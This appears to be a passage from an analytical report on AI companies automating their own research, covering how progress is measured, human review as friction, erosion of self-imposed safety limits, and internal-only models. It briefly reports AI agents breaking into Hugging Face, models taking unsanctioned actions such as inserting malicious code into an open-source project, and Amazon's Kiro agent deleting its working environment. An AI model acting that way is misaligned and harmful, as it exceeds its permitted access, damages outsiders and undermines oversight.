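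There is also the question of what a point on the index means. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, compares the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index of this type, to IQ. The size of each step depends on the statistical model behind the scale, so going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. The post also describes a model's chance of outscoring someone on a maths test rising from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. On a common scale, the logarithm of the odds, these are two equal steps:

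ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2

The model's ability may not have grown by equal amounts. If Google's index has a scale like this, a straight line on it might not mean a constant rate of progress.

Such measures can show acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four of them and found a clear acceleration in several around the release of reasoning models in 2024. At that time, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code, so automated research was probably not the cause. A new training method had apparently made models improve faster, at least in mathematics and programming, where it's easy to check answers automatically. According to the forum post, the acceleration may instead reflect a flaw the measurements share, since people design benchmarks around what current models can and can't do. Either way, an acceleration in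 these measures would not by itself prove that AI had sped up the research.

### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and Google's steady progress come from different companies, but each company probably has a similar gap between code output and research progress. Friction would explain the gap if changes and experiments are waiting for people. Alternatively, there may be too few chips to run what the agents write, or the agents may choose experiments that teach the company little. The extra code may not matter much, or research may already be faster and the index may not show it.

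Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without Claude, nobody would have spent four years on them, so counting them as four years of progress would be misleading.

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, several of which would help measure the combined effect of these frictions. One is how researchers divide their hours, as recorded by time-tracking software. Others are how a company divides its compute and how much its efficiency improves each year, measured by the drop in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

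Each explanation predicts a different combination:

| Explanation | Researchers' time | Chips | Compute needed for a fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | More hours on reviews, permissions and repeat checks | Some stand idle while work waits for approval | Falls at the usual rate |
| Too few chips | More hours planning and waiting for runs | All busy, with a queue of approved experiments | Falls at the usual rate |
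| Weak research taste | More hours sorting through results | All busy, but few results change a decision | Falls at the usual rate |
| Low-value extra output | More hours on tools and cleanup | About as many research experiments as before | Falls at the usual rate |
| Index misses a speedup | Fewer hours for each useful result | No particular pattern | Falls faster than before |

The last column is the best place to start because it separates progress in methods from growth in chips. If efficiency is improving faster than it used to while the index rises steadily, the index is missing some of the acceleration. If efficiency is improving at the old rate, the explanation has to be among the first four. A sudden jump could come from one good idea unrelated to agents, so Chan and colleagues look for improvements that are both large and sustained.

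A shortage of chips and weak research taste are the hardest causes to separate, because both keep the chips busy. To tell them apart, a company would have to record whether each experiment's result changed what anyone did next, which none of the 14 metrics counts directly. The company needs more chips if the share of useful experiments holds steady while the queue grows, but if that share falls as agents run more experiments, extra chips would mostly add useless ones.

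Time records also need interpretation. A researcher who spends ten hours a week checking agents' results may be following an unnecessary rule, or the agents may be making enough mistakes to justify the time. The company could count how often the checks catch a mistake. Another proposed metric, the share of AI outputs that turn out to have defects at each level of oversight, would also help. If lightly checked work has no more defects than heavily checked work of the same difficulty, most of the extra checking is friction.

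Some of the easier metrics could mislead. Compute's share of research spending should rise as machines replace labour, but it also rises when a company buys more compute. If a company spends $9 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff, doubling the compute raises its share from 90% to 95% without any automation. The number of researchers could also fall because of automation or because people leave for other reasons. Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and other senior researchers left Google this year, and no one thinks they left because of agents.

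Chan and colleagues think it is relatively easy for companies to track headcount, the division of compute and compute's share of spending. Time tracking takes more work and raises privacy concerns. The researchers also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the metrics, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Google DeepMind could start by disclosing how much compute its agents control and how many hours people spend on the 88% of code changes that need human involvement.

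### Testing friction directly

Measurements like these show correlations. Experiments would be more convincing, and friction is easier to experiment on than the other causes because managers can order it removed. For example, a company could let a random half of its low-risk research changes skip human review for a month. If the experiments using those changes finish much sooner than the rest and contain no more errors, review was slowing research. If they reach the cluster sooner but then wait there, the limit is the supply of chips.

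Trials can also compare people working alone, agents working alone and the two working together on research tasks. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of such trials as moderate, since skilled participants are expensive and the results depend heavily on which tasks the organisers pick. Companies also may not want to publish the results. A finding that agents do much worse without people would undercut their marketing, and the opposite finding could cause public alarm about jobs or a loss of control.

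Anthropic may be able to learn something similar with little effort from its new 14-day wait, which applies to capabilities research but not to safety research. It could record how many experiments each group finishes. The safety group should speed up at the start of the wait and the capabilities group at the end. Two weeks is too short to show whether finishing more experiments leads to better models, and the groups do different work, but the comparison would repeat with every frontier model.

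The most informative result might be that capabilities researchers get a clearly better model and still finish about as many useful experiments a week as before. That would mean something other than the model was limiting them, and Anthropic could then check whether its chips had been busy or idle during those weeks.

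## Whether limits that companies set for themselves will last

A manager who can waive code review for a month as an experiment can also waive it permanently. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed a pledge to pause dangerous development, and in November it postponed its next model, though it was not required to. Neither decision needed approval from anyone outside the company. Important limits are harder to change in a licensed profession such as medicine.

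### Compared with medicine

No law requires an AI company to have people review its code. In a hospital, by contrast, the law reserves prescribing for licensed people, so the director can't let a model prescribe drugs without a doctor, however good the model is.

| | Licensed prescribing | Code review at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who can waive it | Lawmakers, or a regulator they have authorised | Managers, and sometimes the team itself |
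| How fast | Usually months or years | The same day |
| Who bears the cost of an error | The patient, then the doctor and hospital if the patient sues | Mostly the company, unless the error harms outsiders |
| Who would notice a waiver | Pharmacists, patients, insurers and the licensing board | Staff, and outsiders only if someone tells them |

The law on prescribing also binds competing hospitals, so a hospital that obeys it loses no patients to a less careful rival. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation also constrain doctors, and that this overlap keeps them from handing their decisions to a chatbot. An AI company's limits on itself overlap too, but the same few executives control most of them.

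California requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which gives the frameworks slightly more legal force than code review has. A developer can still rewrite its framework, however.

All this supports the claim that AI companies face less friction than most employers when they automate important work, but not the claim that they face little friction. A two-day wait for a reviewer delays work just as much when a manager requires it as when a law does. The law also leaves doctors free to use AI for much of their work. Most doctors in a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite already used AI, often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes, and an agent on a training cluster may well need more approvals than a doctor needs for such tasks.

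How easily a company could remove a limit is a poor measure of how much that limit delays work today. Ease of removal matters more for forecasts, because a company could remove much of its friction in a week if its leaders wanted to.

### Why the limits might erode

A company that drops a slow check gets its results sooner, and its rivals must then drop their own checks or risk falling behind. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said that companies keep building despite the risks because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A company that sincerely holds that fear can still end up dropping the same checks as its competitors.

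The executives and engineers who set the rules are also the people the rules slow down. They notice each delay but can't see the accidents that the rules prevent, so exceptions are easy to grant and become habits. Anthropic eventually gave Claude access that the company would once have refused, and a change like that can happen without anyone abolishing a rule.

In February, Anthropic loosened a rule in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in response to competition. Under the old policy, as Semafor summarises it, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic now promises a delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). One Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments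 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic itself gave other reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a long laboratory trial helped little because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

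These are reasonable objections to the old policy, and the new one added duties, including outside review of the company's risk reports in some circumstances. But the timing supports the view that self-imposed limits erode. The pledge lasted about two and a half years, while it was easy to keep. Anthropic had met its Level 3 requirements at what it considered reasonable cost, and it chose to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels.

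Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for the race they now cite. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### Why some limits might last

Errors in AI research often hurt the company that makes them. If an agent ruins a month-long training run, the company loses that time and computing power, and perhaps its place in the market. Even without regulation, it has enough reason to be careful with such runs.

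A company that thinks only about its own interests should keep a check as long as

p × C > D

Here *p* is the chance that the check catches a serious error, *C* is what the error would cost the company, and *D* is the cost of the delay. Suppose a check takes a day, which costs $20,000 in lost work, and one time in 100 it catches an error that would cost $3 million.

| Situation | Expected saving | Cost of delay | Worth keeping? |
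|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $30,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Agents triple the work done in a day | $30,000 | $60,000 | No |
| Agents also triple the damage an error does | $90,000 | $60,000 | Yes |

As research speeds up, each check holds up more work, which gives companies a reason to weaken or drop it. But more capable agents with wider access also do more damage when they go wrong, which is a reason to keep checks or add new ones. The balance between these will differ from check to check, and a company may drop its review of small experiments while adding approvals on the training cluster.

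The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company. If the same error would also do $10 million of damage to them, the check in the second row would be worth $130,000 to everyone combined, but the company would still drop it. Limits that protect the company's own work are therefore likely to last longer than those that protect outsiders, unless lawsuits, customers or regulators make the company pay for the harm.

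An incident can give a company reason to tighten its own limits almost overnight. In July, agents running on an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, but it also brought OpenAI embarrassment and scrutiny, and OpenAI withdrew the model even from its own researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations to add monitoring and guardrails. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the incident had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about scaling safely. The UK AI Security Institute had meanwhile documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cybersecurity tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

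Each company's position in August was a poor guide to what it would do by winter. That month OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model and introduced new safety practices because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said in the same month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed pretraining, and customers could use a later version of Astra.

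The events of 2026 partly fit both arguments. Companies steadily reduced human checks on ordinary code, while they loosened their limits on the most capable models in February and tightened them after July. The stricter limits have been in place for less than five months, so it is too early to tell whether companies will remain cautious as memories of the incidents fade.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

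The evidence that Amazon restored human checks after AI caused trouble is weaker than it first appeared, though people often cite the company as an example.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported on a briefing note for a meeting about outages at Amazon's online shop. One outage that month had kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the passages Orosz quotes, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, added that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

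Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the one incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

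Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. But Roytburg also reports that CNBC obtained internal documents in which Treadwell said Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

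An earlier incident is just as contested. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working in, and a cost calculator for cloud customers went down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, Amazon blamed an engineer's misconfigured access controls, said the same problem could have happened with any tool, and said no customers had contacted it about the disruption.

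A senior executive likely proposed the sign-off rule in writing, since reporters saw the documents. There is no good evidence that Amazon put the rule into force, and the company denies that it did. Treadwell may have described a plan that never took effect, or a practice in one division that Amazon doesn't count as a new requirement. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to play down any link between AI tools and outages.

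Amazon's case is much weaker evidence that incidents bring rules back than OpenAI's, because OpenAI announced its own restrictions. Amazon's case does suggest that at least one executive's first response to outages was to propose more human checks.

### Pressure from staff

Employees can resist the weakening of these limits in a way outsiders can't, because they would notice if a company waived a rule. Some are also very hard to replace, and pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how this gives them leverage over their employers.

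More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed the concerns. OpenAI employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, its president, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

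These results mostly concern politics, and none is a rule about how agents do research. OpenAI says its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology, so the staff may be claiming some credit for changes executives already wanted. Dissent also has limits. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

Employees' leverage may also shrink as automation advances. A researcher's threat to leave matters because the company needs people to run its research, but it will need fewer of them if agents take over more of the work. Employees would then have the least power to restrain automated research when the company was doing the most of it.

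By November the argument had moved from politics to whether the models were safe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. The sources are unnamed, and nobody has counted how many of their colleagues agree.

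One option under debate is for companies to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. That would slow the public's access to AI, but AI research could still speed up.

### Whether organisations adopt AI slowly

If companies did keep their best models to themselves, how quickly an organisation can put a new model to use would matter a great deal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that this holds even if AI keeps improving, because after someone develops a capability, others have to build products with it, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

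Such delays are well documented outside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. Roytburg cites Anthropic research which found that AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and mathematics but was automating only about 33%.

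Most of these delays are shorter at a company that builds the tools it uses, because its engineers know a model before its release and hardly any laws apply to their use of it. Anthropic's rapid move to lightly supervised AI work suggests that reluctance to adopt AI isn't what slows these companies down.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument fits AI companies better. They don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. The supply of chips is one such obstacle. *Lab vs. Life*, a response to the essay, asks whether companies can develop advanced AI in an "ivory tower". If a model has to learn from real hospitals and offices, slow adoption there will also slow AI research.

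Commenting on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan warned against treating delegated tasks as evidence of faster progress. He expects agents to take over anything that can be specified as a task, but people would still have to do the essential, hard-to-formalise work between tasks, so they would remain a bottleneck. This matches Google DeepMind's finding of widespread automation without a significant overall speedup.

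But this kind of bottleneck lasts only if agents can't learn the work in between, or if companies decide to keep people there. Narayanan wants them to, because he considers human involvement essential for staying in control. He also accepts that fully closed-loop self-improvement, with AI building its successors, could break the balance. He and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement, and he repeated the exception in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026).

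Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of transformation. They could be right about society even if an AI company automated all of its research. Hospitals, for example, could take ten years to adopt what the company's agents invented in one. Their argument is a good reason to expect slow effects outside AI companies, but it gives little support for expecting slow automation within them.

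### If the best models stay inside

Companies already use some models only internally. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic presented this as ordinary practice, since it trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell. Model 2 shows that internal-only use is practical, but not that a company would withhold its main product for safety.

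Most outside checks begin when a company releases a model. Customers find the model's faults, independent researchers test it and rivals study it. A company that never released its best model would avoid nearly all of these checks on it. The company's safety framework and its summaries for California would still cover internal use, but the company writes both documents itself.

What the company could do with the model would then depend on the model's abilities, the supply of chips and the company's own frictions. Of these, only the frictions are rules and habits that people could tighten to make the research safer, and the company could remove all of them.

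An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports this. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage, and the company found out what the model could do when the model was already inside someone else's systems.

Executives who can't sell access to their best model may also have more reason to use it to build a better one, since that may be its most valuable remaining use. Chips that would have run it for customers could run experiments instead. But a company that sold only older models could lose revenue to a rival that released newer ones, and it needs that revenue to buy more chips. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies keep their best models in-house but sell products for business, science or mathematics that use them. That would protect some of the income but restore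 little of the outside testing.

Narayanan suggests that governments regulate the closed loop, which he thinks is a more important and more practical target than the computing power used in training. Such a law would have to apply inside the company, during research, because the company might not release anything for a regulator to examine.
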